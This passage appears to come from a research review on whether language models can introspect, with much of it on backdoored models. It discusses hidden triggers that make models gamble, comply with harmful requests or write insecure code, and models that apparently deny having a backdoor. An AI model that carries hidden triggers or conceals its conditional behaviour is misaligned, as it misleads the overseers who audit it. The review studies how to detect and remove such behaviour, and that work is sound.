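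Kutsyk and Zieliński measure how well a model has learned such a behavior by subtracting its average score without the trigger from its average score with it. For risk-taking, that would be

strength = P(risky | trigger) − P(risky | no trigger)

A model that gambles 95% of the time with the trigger and 5% of the time without it has a strength of 0.90, while one that always gambles has a strength of 0 because the trigger doesn't change how often it gambles.

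An accurate self-report from the first model might be "I play safe, but I gamble if the prompt contains the code word." This includes the fact that the behavior depends on a trigger, what the model does when the trigger is present, and what the trigger is. A model could get any of these right without the others. It can often guess correctly whether a trigger exists, since that is a yes-or-no question, but the trigger itself is harder to guess because it could be almost any piece of text.

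### The control model

If a model trained this way says that its behavior depends on a hidden condition, the behavior it learned may not be the reason. It might have said the same before training, or seeing strange code words in the training data might have made it more likely to say so.

Researchers train a control model on the same triggers and risky answers, but in the control's data the trigger doesn't predict which answer is correct. If the model trained with the real link more often reports that its behavior depends on a trigger, that link is the likely cause.

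Questioning the original model, before any of this training, is also useful. It has no implanted trigger, so the share of its answers that report one is the rate of false reports.

### A failed replication on Gemma 3

Betley and colleagues reported partial success with conditional risk-taking. The *Interim Research Report* summarizes their finding as showing that a model can "(somewhat)" report that it has a backdoor. The report then tried to repeat the result on Gemma 3 12B with the same four triggers. It used ten questions about whether the model had a hidden condition, each asked with the answers in both orders.

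They ran two versions of the experiment. The second was closer to the original study because, when the trigger was absent, the model learned to answer as it had before training rather than to play safe.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behavior with the trigger | Risky | Risky |
| Trained behavior without the trigger | Safe | Same as the original model |
| Accuracy on held-out choices | Close to 100% | Much worse |
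| Reports of a hidden condition, compared with the control | Less often | More often |
| Reports of a hidden condition, compared with the untrained model | Less often | About as often |

In the first version, Wang and colleagues report that the models' accuracy on new questions was approximately 1.0, so the models had learned the condition and not just memorized the training set. But these models reported a hidden condition less often than models that had none.

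The second version is harder to interpret. The models with a hidden condition claimed to have one more often than the control did, which alone would suggest a successful replication, but the untrained model claimed one just as often as they did without having it. Any fine-tuning on these questions may make Gemma less willing to claim a hidden condition, and having a real one may offset that effect. If so, the control would be the fairer comparison, and the models would have some awareness of their condition. But these models had learned the condition poorly, so they had less to report, and a difference on ten questions could easily be chance.

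### Luck, size or trained denial

The researchers first considered luck, the size of the model and a bug as explanations. The first version's results were nearly the reverse of the original study's, and a sign error in the code could have caused that. They decided that the second version ruled out such an error, because its control did report a condition less often.

The luck explanation applies mainly to the original study's success. Fine-tuning changes a model in many small ways, and some of these changes may by chance push the answers to a few questions in the expected direction. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over four triggers and found that the trained models did worse than the untrained one, so bad luck with a single trigger can't explain Gemma's failure. Training many copies of a larger model, each from a different random start, would show whether the original success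 was luck.

Model size is a plausible explanation, because the original study used GPT-4o, and Gemma 3 12B is probably far smaller. Among other models, larger ones gave better reports in Atkinson and colleagues' purchase experiment, but not in the unaided tests by Shenoy and colleagues, which covered many conditional behaviors and models with up to 14 billion weights. If size is the explanation, the ability must appear only in models larger than that.

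A commenter on the *Interim Research Report*, who seems to have worked on the original study, suggested another explanation. In the first version, the model learned to choose safe options whenever the trigger was absent, and the questions about hidden conditions didn't include the trigger. Admitting to a backdoor sounds unsafe, so this training may also have taught the model to deny having one. The control's behavior in the first version fits this explanation. Its training mixed risky and safe answers whether or not the trigger was present, so it had learned less caution and would be less likely to deny having a backdoor.

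The explanation fits the second version less well, as the report's author pointed out in reply. Those models were not trained to play safe, yet they still did not report a condition more often than the untrained model. The control also counts against the explanation. It had learned to take some risks even without the trigger, so if boldness made a model more likely to report a backdoor, the control should have reported one more often than the models that had one, but it did so less often.

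Even so, the commenter's suggestion is a good reason to train the models in these experiments on something other than risk. A question about hidden conditions is partly about safety, so any change in a model's general caution can change its answer in either direction. The commenter proposed using the impatient models from the original study's appendix instead, and added that the team had never tried them with triggers. Preferring $100 now to $150 next year has no obvious connection with admitting to a backdoor. If a model that was impatient only with the trigger reported a hidden condition more often than both its control and the untrained model, general caution would be an unlikely explanation.

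Another test for trained denial would be to swap the two behaviors, so that the model gambles by default and plays safe when it sees the trigger. If safety training causes denial, this model should report a hidden condition more readily than the first version, even though both conditions are equally strong.

### How a constant vector produces conditional behavior

Wang and colleagues also trained the conditional behavior into Gemma with a single steering vector. They added the same vector at the last position before the answer, whether or not the trigger was in the prompt. It seems odd that a constant change could make the model take risks in one case and avoid them in the other.

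Their proposed explanation involves the attention part of each layer. Every position in the text has a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the information it can pass on. The position that is collecting information has a query. The better its query matches a key, the more of that position's value it receives. Leaving out a scaling constant, the share that comes from position j is

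a_j = e^(q · k_j) / Σ_i e^(q · k_i)

where q is the query and each k is a key. The result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share.

The model calculates the query q from the activations at the last position, so adding a vector x there changes the query to roughly q + Qx, where Q is the matrix that turns activations into queries. Suppose Qx matches the trigger's key and no others. In a prompt with 50 positions that all match the original query equally well, the trigger gets 2% of the attention. If the vector raises the trigger's attention score by 5, its share becomes e⁵ / (e⁵ + 49), or about 75%. In a prompt without the trigger, no key matches Qx, so the vector leaves the shares almost unchanged.

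The trigger's value must also push the model toward risk. Wang and colleagues suggest that some values at the trigger already happen to do this, in which case the vector only has to make the model attend to them.

To test this, they replaced the queries at the last position with those from the original model. When they did this in all layers, the trigger stopped working, so the vector does seem to act through the queries. The test doesn't show that the trigger's values point toward risk, and they call their evidence preliminary.

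This mechanism would also help explain why the model doesn't report the condition. The vector for unconditional risk-taking pushes toward boldness in every prompt, whereas a vector that works through attention mostly changes which part of the prompt the model uses. A question about hidden conditions doesn't contain the trigger, so the changed query has nothing to match. The mechanism also doesn't make the answer "yes, my behavior depends on something" more probable. But the vector's simplicity can't fully explain the failure, because models with ordinary LoRA adapters did not report the condition either.

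The commenter also wondered whether the models would report having a backdoor if the question itself contained the trigger. They might, since the trigger would make them bolder. That would be weak evidence that they can detect that their behavior depends on the trigger, because a model that had only become bolder would give the same answer.

### Reporting the behavior but not the trigger

Models can learn to report what they do under a hidden condition even when the trigger is absent. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 models, each to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a code containing three particular digits. They used 4,660 of them to train an adapter that makes a model name its hidden topic, then tested it on the other 100. On a five-point scale of accuracy, Qwen3-4B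 scored 1.21 when the researchers asked what topic it had been trained on, and 4.76 with the adapter.

The researchers then trained an adapter for each of five base models to name the three digits instead. Every adapter failed on all 100 test models. Random guessing would be right once in 1,000 attempts, so 500 failures are what one would expect if the adapters had learned nothing about the triggers.

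Goel and colleagues compare the problem to a computer program that prints "yes" when someone enters the right password but stores the password only in scrambled form. Anyone reading the program can see that it might print "yes", but can't work out what to type. Similarly, a model may have learned to recognize its trigger without storing it in a form it can write down. The researchers admit this is partly speculation.

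Kutsyk and Zieliński provide evidence that reports of the behavior depend on what the model has learned, not just on what it has seen. They trained Qwen3-14B to answer in French when the prompt contained a hidden trigger, and saved five versions during training. They then trained a separate reporting adapter for each version, and counted a success if any of five answers to a question mentioned switching to French, even if it didn't name the trigger. The success rate was at most 8% for early versions, where the strength of the conditional behavior was 0.26 or less, and above 50% once the strength reached 0.70.

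### The reversal curse

A more general weakness of language models may also make triggers hard to name. A model trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" may be unable to answer "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" This failure to recall a fact in reverse order is called the reversal curse. It affects facts learned in training, and models are much more flexible with facts in the prompt.

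The cause lies in what the model learns to predict. Ordinary training teaches it to predict later words from earlier ones, so it learns to continue from the director to the film and gets no practice in the other direction. Training with a trigger is just as one-sided. The trigger is in the prompt and the gamble is in the answer, so the model learns P(gamble | trigger). Naming the trigger requires the reverse:

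P(trigger | gamble) = P(gamble | trigger) × P(trigger) / P(gamble)

A model that encoded how every possible trigger affected its choices could, in principle, use this formula to find the most probable trigger. But it would have to compare a huge number of candidates, which its training never required.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested which part of training lets models recall facts in reverse. With ordinary training, models recalled almost none of the reversed facts. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to fill in hidden words, using examples that showed a sentence with gaps and then the full sentence. Its accuracy on reversed facts about fictional celebrities rose to 45%. When they never hid the name at the start of the sentence, so the model never had to work it out from the rest, accuracy fell to 0%.

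A trigger that appears only in prompts should be especially hard for a model to report, because the model never has to produce it. Shenoy and colleagues saw this pattern in models that had learned to answer encoded harmful requests. With an introspection adapter, the models could report that they answered harmful requests, but they never mentioned the code, whose name had appeared only in users' messages.

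A model that can recall a fact in both directions may still have stored it as two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. They also trained a simple classifier to recognize the step from a fact to its reverse, but in the Gemma model it could not distinguish that step from the step to an unrelated fact. So a model that learns to name its trigger through extra training may have stored a new fact about the trigger rather than gained access to what drives its behavior.

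The reversal curse doesn't explain the result on Gemma 3 12B, however, because those questions asked only whether a hidden condition existed. A model could answer them without being able to name the trigger.

### Teaching a model to name its trigger

*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found models could not name their triggers after ordinary training, but that adding reversed examples to the training data helped GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In a reversed example, the model sees an answer and learns to produce the question that led to it, including any trigger.

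Shen and colleagues tried this on two smaller models. A trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, and another made Qwen2.5-Coder 7B write insecure code. The researchers told each model what the trigger would do and asked it to guess the trigger. They scored each guess s′ against the true trigger s by the share of words or word fragments they had in common:

score = |s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|

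An exact match scores 1, and a guess made up of the correct word and one wrong word scores 0.5. The researchers let the models guess up to 200 times for each prompt and counted only the best guess.

After ordinary training, both models scored 0. After training with reversed examples, they scored 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses. Shen and colleagues suggest that small models lack the necessary reasoning ability, and that the triggers they used had more complex effects than those in the original study. Their test was also harder than that of Betley and colleagues, who had shown the model an answer, asked for a complete prompt that might have led to it, and checked whether the trigger was somewhere in that prompt.

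Next, Shen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. The model proposed a trigger, and the researchers added it to ten requests to a frozen copy of the same model. The reward depended mainly on how often the trigger worked, with a bonus for short guesses. The researchers never revealed the correct answer.

Shen and colleagues tested this on five triggers with different effects. Before reinforcement learning, the best score was 0.008, with only five guesses per prompt. Afterward, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.0. In four of the five cases, the reward stayed near zero at first and then rose very quickly, in one case reaching about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. They call this the emergence of "backdoor self-awareness".

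### Self-knowledge or search

The sudden rise could also come from a successful search. During training, the model tries one possible trigger after another and learns which ones work, so it can succeed without knowing anything about the trigger beforehand. The researchers also told the model what the trigger would do and tested its guesses, which is help that a self-report shouldn't need.

Reusing good guesses also makes a sudden rise in the reward more likely. Such guesses were so rare at first that the model learned little from them, so the researchers saved the most promising ones and reused them in later steps. In one experiment without this reuse, the reward leveled off at about 0.3. The model had proposed the correct trigger 13 times, but these guesses were too scattered to learn from. With reuse, one lucky guess could influence the training repeatedly, and the reward would jump soon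 after.

The models' mistakes also look like the results of a search. The coding model often proposed phrases that were not its trigger but still made it write insecure code. Another model's trigger was one symbol repeated ten times, but it proposed five repetitions, which worked as well and received a larger bonus for being short. The reward favored any text with the right effect, whether or not it had been in the training data.

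But blind search can't explain the experiment with the 13 correct guesses, where the trigger was a made-up phrase of several words run together. At the study's usual settings of 100 prompts, eight guesses per prompt and ten rounds, the model would make about 8,000 guesses. It would be extremely unlikely to hit on such a phrase even once by chance, so it must have drawn on something it had stored.

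The model probably learned the trigger from the reversed examples, which trained it to write out prompts containing the trigger. When Shen and colleagues skipped these examples, reinforcement learning failed. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have found and strengthened a faint memory of the trigger, rather than relying on trial and error alone. But the model could remember this text from its training data without knowing that the trigger causes its behavior.

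Some of the other triggers came from earlier research papers, so the models' training data might have included text about them before the experiment. Such exposure can't explain the results with the made-up phrase, but it is a reason to use new triggers in future tests.

To help separate self-knowledge from search, researchers could give the guessing task to a second model that had never seen the trigger, while still testing its guesses on the first. If the second model found the trigger just as quickly, self-knowledge would not be needed to explain the first model's success. Researchers could also implant two triggers in one model, use reinforcement learning to teach it to name one of them, and then ask for the other without testing any guesses. If the model had found the first trigger only by searching, it would be no more likely to name the other than it was before the reinforcement learning.

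The distinction matters less for defending against backdoors. Shen and colleagues added the triggers they had found to harmful requests and trained the Llama model to refuse them. The model then complied with 5% of harmful requests containing the real trigger, down from 79%.

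## What would make a self-report introspective

When a model trained on risky choices calls itself risk-seeking, it may be introspecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states, one that most people think is not available to anyone else. Whether the model's answer counts as introspective depends on what else could have produced it and how strictly we define introspection.

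### The argument from the design

The case for introspection works by elimination:

1. No example in the fine-tuning data described the pattern, so the model is not repeating a description.
2. The prompt contains none of the model's past choices, so the model is not reading the pattern off them.
3. The answer is correct, and models trained on opposite choices give opposite answers, so it is not a lucky guess.
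4. The model must therefore have access to its own disposition.

The three premises are fairly secure, although the first covers only the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, the model learned from a huge amount of human writing, in which people who gamble often describe themselves as risk-takers. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that such data also includes demonstrations of introspection, which a model can imitate. The model could therefore have learned from human writing which self-descriptions go with which choices, though not which choices it would later be trained to make.

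The conclusion is less secure, because the premises don't rule out every alternative. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, the training may also have instilled the matching self-description directly. The two explanations correspond to different causal structures:

Introspection: training → disposition → self-description

Side effect: disposition ← training → self-description

If the self-description is a side effect, training causes it independently of the disposition. Comparing a risky copy of the model with a safe one can't show whether the disposition causes the self-description, because opposite training would reverse both either way.

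A better test would be to change the disposition without further training and check whether the self-description changes too. Kocielnik and colleagues came close to this with their own-choice vectors, which changed models' choices but mostly not their self-reports. This is only weak evidence against introspection, because vectors so specific to one game may not have changed a general disposition.

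Under the side-effect explanation, a model's self-description could be correct without coincidence, even though training on choices never rewards a correct self-description. If the model had already learned from human writing that gambling and calling oneself bold go together, a change that strengthened one would tend to strengthen the other.

This reasoning works less well for the purchase experiment. Nothing in human writing connects Macbeth with low ceilings, so a model that reports his random weights must be drawing on something specific that it stored during training. Even so, Plunkett and colleagues say that fine-tuning may have instilled a tendency to report the weights accurately without any "looking inward", and that they did not test for introspection. The Qwen3 model chose well long before it could report its preferences, so accurate reports don't come automatically with good choices,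 but they could still be a side effect that takes longer to appear.

### Inference from behavior

People can learn about themselves the way they learn about others, by working out what someone is like from what they do. The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory is based on this idea. As Wegner and Finstuen (1977) summarize it, people attribute attitudes to themselves by observing their own behavior and the circumstances in which it occurs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone might know they like Thai food because they have noticed they sometimes drive across town to get it.

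The circumstances matter because they can provide another explanation for the behavior. In an experiment that Bem reinterpreted, people who had just finished a boring task agreed to recommend it for $1, and doing so made them more positive about it. A dollar is a poor reason to praise a boring task, so an onlooker might conclude that the person had enjoyed it. On Bem's theory, people draw the same conclusion about themselves.

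The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a broader version of this idea. In *Knowledge of Our Own Thoughts Is Just as Interpretive...* (2011), he argues that people know their own beliefs, desires and decisions only by interpreting evidence, with the same mental faculty they use to understand others. They just have some extra evidence about themselves, such as inner speech and mental images.

Carruthers relies partly on experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion, such as an argument for higher tuition fees by someone who opposes them. Writers who believe they chose freely later report weaker opposition, or even support. Writers who believe they had little choice report no change, although their arguments are usually just as good. Carruthers thinks the first group feel bad about writing the essay, and that expressing a different opinion makes them feel better. If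 they had direct access to their real opinion, they would notice that they were lying, which should make them feel worse.

A commentator on Carruthers's essay objects that inner speech is evidence of a belief only to someone who knows that the two usually match. A person seems to need some other access to their beliefs to learn that. A language model would not face quite the same problem, because it could learn from people's writing how words, choices and attitudes are related.

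The model can't infer its answers from its past choices, because the questions about it come in a new conversation. Asking for a one-word answer also stops it from drawing conclusions from its own reply as it writes. A model allowed to reason in writing could still invent a few gambles, see which options it picked, and describe itself accordingly, which would be very close to the self-perception Bem described.

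The design does not rule out generalization during training as the source of the self-reports. Training may have turned many examples of risky choices into a single stored tendency that also affects what the model says. The model would then not need to observe or interpret anything when asked about that tendency. Similarly, a model trained on coin flips can say that the coin is biased without introspecting.

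The difference is that the risk-trained model draws a conclusion about itself. One of the main points on which the definitions differ is whether this is enough to make the conclusion introspective.

### Does the training data already imply the answer?

The strictest definition on this point comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They say that a model M1 knows a fact F by introspection if it meets two conditions:

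1. M1 correctly reports F when asked.
2. A stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report F.

One of their examples is the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication." If M1's training data included many examples of negative feedback on its multiplication, M2 could reach the same conclusion, so M1's statement is probably not introspective. Without such feedback, the statement could be introspective.

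The risk finding resembles the case with feedback. Anyone who read the training questions and their risky answers would conclude that a model trained on them takes risks, so the model's self-description is not introspective by this definition. It better fits Binder and colleagues' description of out-of-context reasoning, in which the training data logically or probabilistically implies the new fact.

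A more detailed self-description might count as introspective. Suppose that training on the same questions made a model bold with money but left it cautious about health. M2 could not easily predict this from the data, so a correct self-report would contain information that the data did not imply. The experiments on risk have not tested self-descriptions for this kind of detail.

### Is a causal link enough?

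*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a much weaker requirement. Under its "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

Comșa and Shanahan illustrate the definition with two examples from Google's Gemini models. One model wrote a poem about elephants, and its description of the writing process included reading the poem aloud several times. It had no way to do that, so it was most likely imitating how people describe their writing. Another model described its recent responses as consistent and not very creative, and correctly concluded that its sampling temperature (which controls how random its answers are) was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because the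 temperature had affected the text and the text had affected the conclusion.

Atkinson and colleagues similarly call a report introspective only if it is faithful and also grounded, meaning that it arises from the process it describes. They therefore measured whether the same parts of a model contribute to its choices and its reports.

The risk finding meets the lightweight definition if the internal state is whatever the boldness vector adds to Gemma's activations, because adding the vector changes the self-description. If the state is instead the tendency to gamble, the vector causes both the tendency and the self-description, and there is no evidence that one causes the other. "Risk-seeking" refers to the tendency, but the experimenters can manipulate the vector, so whether the finding meets the definition depends on which of the two the model is describing.

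The lightweight definition also covers cases that few people would call introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person reads it and correctly says they have a fever, a causal process links their internal state to an accurate report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer just as well.

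Language models' estimates of their own sampling temperature had the same problem. Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting, so they were judging the style of the text, as any reader could.

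### An advantage over outsiders

Song and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition. They define introspection as any process that gives information about an AI's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The introspective process can still make mistakes.

This standard is demanding for the risk finding, because an outsider can test the model's risk preference with very little compute. Offering the model a gamble and noting its choice takes roughly one run, the same as getting a one-word self-description. The two copies of Gemma 3 chose so consistently that an outsider who knew only that a copy was either risky or safe could tell which from a single choice about 97% of the time. The self-description would have to be right more often than that to count as introspection.

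The comparison is less one-sided in the purchase experiment, where one choice between two condos reveals little about the five weights, but the model can give a number for each in a single report. Self-reports are most likely to have an advantage when a disposition has many parts or seldom affects behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

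### States and representations of them

A self-report might not be introspective, even if it is more accurate than any outsider's, if it describes something that can't be introspected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally do not believe that people can introspect their character traits directly, the way they can some other mental states. You may notice that you feel nervous now, but to know that you are a cautious person, you need to know how you behave over time.

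Lindsey makes a similar distinction for language models, and prefers to keep "introspection" for access to internal states and to call a model's knowledge of its own behavior self-modeling or self-knowledge. An example of such knowledge is "If I were presented with scenario X, I would respond in manner Y." A disposition to gamble is a collection of if-then facts like this one, so a report of it would ordinarily count as self-modeling.

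For a report to demonstrate introspective awareness of a state, Lindsey sets out four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description is correct.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would lead to a different description.
- **Internality:** the causal influence does not run through the model's earlier output, as it does when a model judges its temperature from its own text.
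- **Metacognitive representation:** the description comes from an internal representation of the state, and is not just a direct translation of the state into words.

The last criterion is the hardest to understand and to test. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model's neurons to make it say "love" while someone asks what it is thinking about. The model replies, "I am thinking about love." It may have started with "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer, and then said "love" only because of the stimulation. If so, the model did not recognize its state before it finished the sentence.

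The risk finding plausibly meets the first three criteria. The self-description is in the right direction, it changes when researchers change the vector, and the model gives a one-word answer in a new conversation, so it has no earlier output to interpret. But the question "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" has the same weakness as the question about love. A vector that makes the word "risk" more probable would produce the correct answer even if the model had no representation of its own attitude.

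Lindsey gets around this by asking questions whose answers the state can't directly supply. A researcher could ask whether the model's attitude to risk is unusual for a language model, and test it with both the boldness vector and its opposite. If a vector only pushes an answer up or down, reversing it should push that answer the other way. A model that answered "unusual" more often with both vectors would be doing something more complicated. The earlier questions about hidden conditions also required more than a push toward risk or safety, and Gemma did badly on them.

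Singh and colleagues argue that even passing such a test would not be enough. They require privileged access, meaning that the model's report depends on more than the input, and second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations. The risk finding meets the first requirement, because the risky and safe copies answer the same question differently. That requirement is weaker than the one set by Binder and colleagues, who compare the model with an outsider who has its training data.

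Second-order computation is much harder to show. Everything a language model does depends on its activations, so a report can depend on them without being about them. A model that classifies a film review as negative is using its activations, but nobody thinks it is introspecting on them. Singh and colleagues compare this distinction to the one between an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in memory, and a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

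They also describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of the activations exceeds a threshold. This rule could be very accurate without monitoring the model's state in any richer sense. A similar rule could make a model call its attitude to risk "unusual" under both the boldness vector and its opposite. Singh and colleagues conclude that accurate answers alone can't establish second-order computation, and that researchers ultimately need evidence about how the model works internally. In the risk experiments, researchers have found a vector that affects the answer, but not a representation of the model's own boldness.

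### A model that has never made a choice

A thought experiment helps to separate these requirements. Someone takes a copy of Gemma that has not been fine-tuned on choices and adds the boldness vector from another copy that learned to gamble. Before the model has seen any gambles, they ask it whether it prefers risk or safety. It answers "risk", and it would accept a gamble if offered one.

The real experiments came close to this, since vectors taken from an adapter worked without the adapter. The model's answer depends on the vector's effect inside the model. It can't be an inference from the model's past choices, because the model has made none. The model also didn't learn about its boldness from training examples, because its training contained nothing about the vector. This looks more like introspection than anything in the original experiment.

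But the vector could affect the answer without the model detecting it. The encyclopedia describes a kind of self-expression in which a person learns to say "I'm in pain!" instead of "ow!" The statement is accurate and the pain causes it, but the person doesn't first check whether they are in pain. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this introspection. The steered model's answer of "risk" might similarly be an expression of boldness that takes the form of a self-description.

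Suppose we add a vector built from descriptions of risk-takers to another copy of the model. As in the experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, it calls itself bolder but gambles no more than before. If a model could check its own disposition, this copy should notice that it is still cautious. Its mistake suggests that self-descriptions follow the added vector, whether or not the disposition has changed. This is not conclusive, because introspection can go wrong, as when someone mistakes a passing feeling of confidence for courage.

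The definition in *Looking Inward* has an odd consequence in this thought experiment. The steered model's answer would count as introspective, because the model has no training data that implies it is bold, so M2 would have no basis for saying so. The answer of the model that learned to gamble would not count, even though both models could have the same vector in their activations and produce the same answer by the same process.

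Binder and colleagues avoid a contradiction by saying that their definition only rules out certain sources of a fact and doesn't specify how a model accesses it. The definition therefore works best as a standard of evidence. When the training data already implies the self-description, the experiment can't show introspection, but introspection might still have occurred.

### Lindsey's interpretation of the vector result

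Models still describe themselves as risk-seeking when training can change only a steering vector. From this, Lindsey suggests that their self-awareness comes "at least in part, from an introspective mechanism" like those in Lindsey's own experiments.

In the most relevant of those experiments, Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. Lindsey added a vector for a particular concept on some trials and nothing on others. When the vector represented text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything from which they could have inferred it.

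The parallel with Gemma is real, since in both cases researchers add a vector and the model says something accurate about its effect. It also helps with the objection that a disposition is not a state. A person's boldness may have no effect on their thoughts while they read about history, but the Gemma adapter added nearly the same vector whether the text was about a gamble or about Admiral Nelson. This kind of boldness is more like a constant mood than a character trait, so a report of it could be a report of a current state.

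However, Claude first had to say whether there was an injected thought at all, which Lindsey considers the interesting part. Once a model has noticed the injection, Lindsey writes, it is not surprising that it goes on to talk about the concept, as models typically do under steering. Gemma did not have to notice anything, because the question already named risk as the subject and the vector only had to affect which way the answer leaned. The risk result therefore resembles the part of the Claude experiment that Lindsey finds unsurprising.

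Later work weakens the parallel further. Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models can detect that something is wrong without being able to identify the injected concept. If so, the mechanism that detects injections can't explain why Gemma says "risk" instead of "safety", because that answer depends entirely on what the vector represents.

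Singh and colleagues also question what the models are detecting. They added trials in which the prompt pushed a model toward a concept without anyone changing its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the prompt's influence from an injection. The models seem to be reporting that something was unusual, rather than specifically that someone had changed their activations. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better.

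Lindsey's interpretation remains possible, since the vector result shows that something inside the model causes the self-description. But Wang and colleagues' explanation needs fewer assumptions. If the vector strengthens a general concept of boldness, it will change answers about risk wherever that concept matters, including answers about the model itself. To support the introspective interpretation, researchers would need to find a part of the model that responds to the model's own boldness but not to boldness in general. They would also need to show that disabling this part removes the self-description while leaving the choices unchanged.

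## Whether models know more about themselves than an outside observer

Researchers can test for privileged access without looking inside a model. They ask one model, M1, to predict something about its own behavior, and ask another model, M2, to make the same prediction about M1 after giving it the same evidence. Then they compare the two:

advantage = accuracy of M1 about M1 − accuracy of M2 about M1

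If the advantage is zero, M1's self-description may still be correct, but an outside observer could have given it too. Choosing M2 is hard because M1 can outperform a weaker or very different model without any introspection.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test. They recorded how models responded to ordinary prompts, then asked the models hypothetical questions about those responses, such as what the second character would be or whether the response would favor a short-term or a long-term option. They fine-tuned one model, M1, on correct answers about itself and another, M2, on the same facts about M1, then tested both on new prompts.

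Llama 3 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. In another comparison, a model predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, and an outside observer did so 36.6% of the time.

A follow-up test more closely resembles choice fine-tuning. The researchers used further training to change the behavior of a model that had learned to predict itself, without teaching it any new predictions. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, which a stored list of facts about the old behavior can't explain.

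The advantage had limits. Models were no better than outsiders at predicting whether a hint or a user's objection would sway them. For some properties of long responses, their predictions were no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The training also did not clearly improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge.

M1 may simulate its answer by working out internally how it would respond and then describing that response. M2 can't do this because it would respond differently. Simulation would also explain the failure on long responses, since neither model can work through a long response internally before it starts writing. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation is privileged access but deny that it involves second-order computation, since the model only has to do what it would have done anyway.

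A model could describe its attitude to risk in the same way, by imagining a gamble and noticing which option it would take. The description would be accurate and would change as soon as the attitude did.

### Counting similarity between models

GPT-4o might have predicted Llama poorly only because the two models differ in many ways. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) accounted for such differences in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, a study of 21 open models. They did not train any of the models to predict itself.

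They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. A model's direct preference is the difference between the log probabilities it gives to the two sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Its stated preference comes from asking it which sentence is better English. The researchers correlated the stated preferences of each model A with the direct preferences of every model B, including A itself. In simplified form, they then fitted

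correlation = a + b × similarity(A, B) + c × [A = B]

where [A = B] is 1 when a model is paired with itself and 0 otherwise. A positive c would mean that models know more about themselves than their similarity to other models can explain.

They found no such effect. Models that were more alike predicted each other better, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a model that differed only in its random starting weights. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, had the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where no right answer could make the models agree.

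This is a better control than the one in *Looking Inward*, but the test was unlikely to detect introspection. Even within a single model, stated and direct preferences never correlated above 0.25, so the answers contained little information about any model's probabilities. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. The experiments by Betley and colleagues suggest that the original models may already have associated the fine-tuning data, such as unsafe code, with the matching self-descriptions.

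Song and colleagues got a similar result in their separate paper on sampling temperature. Models guessed their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models guessed it.

### Why trained self-predictors give mixed results

Recent studies have repeated the comparison with models trained to explain themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. One version of each model was trained on claims about its own behavior, and another on claims about the other model's. Each model judged claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself.

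*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) found that Qwen could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could. In another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the models had an advantage in predicting their own behavior when asked how often a change to the prompt would alter the answer. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

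Other results suggest that models have an advantage over outside observers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer built by adding fine-tuned weights to the assistant it reports on. This observer outperformed external models trained on the same data. However, its training used only outputs that anyone could see, so it may have learned to predict the assistant's behavior without learning to report the assistant's internal states.

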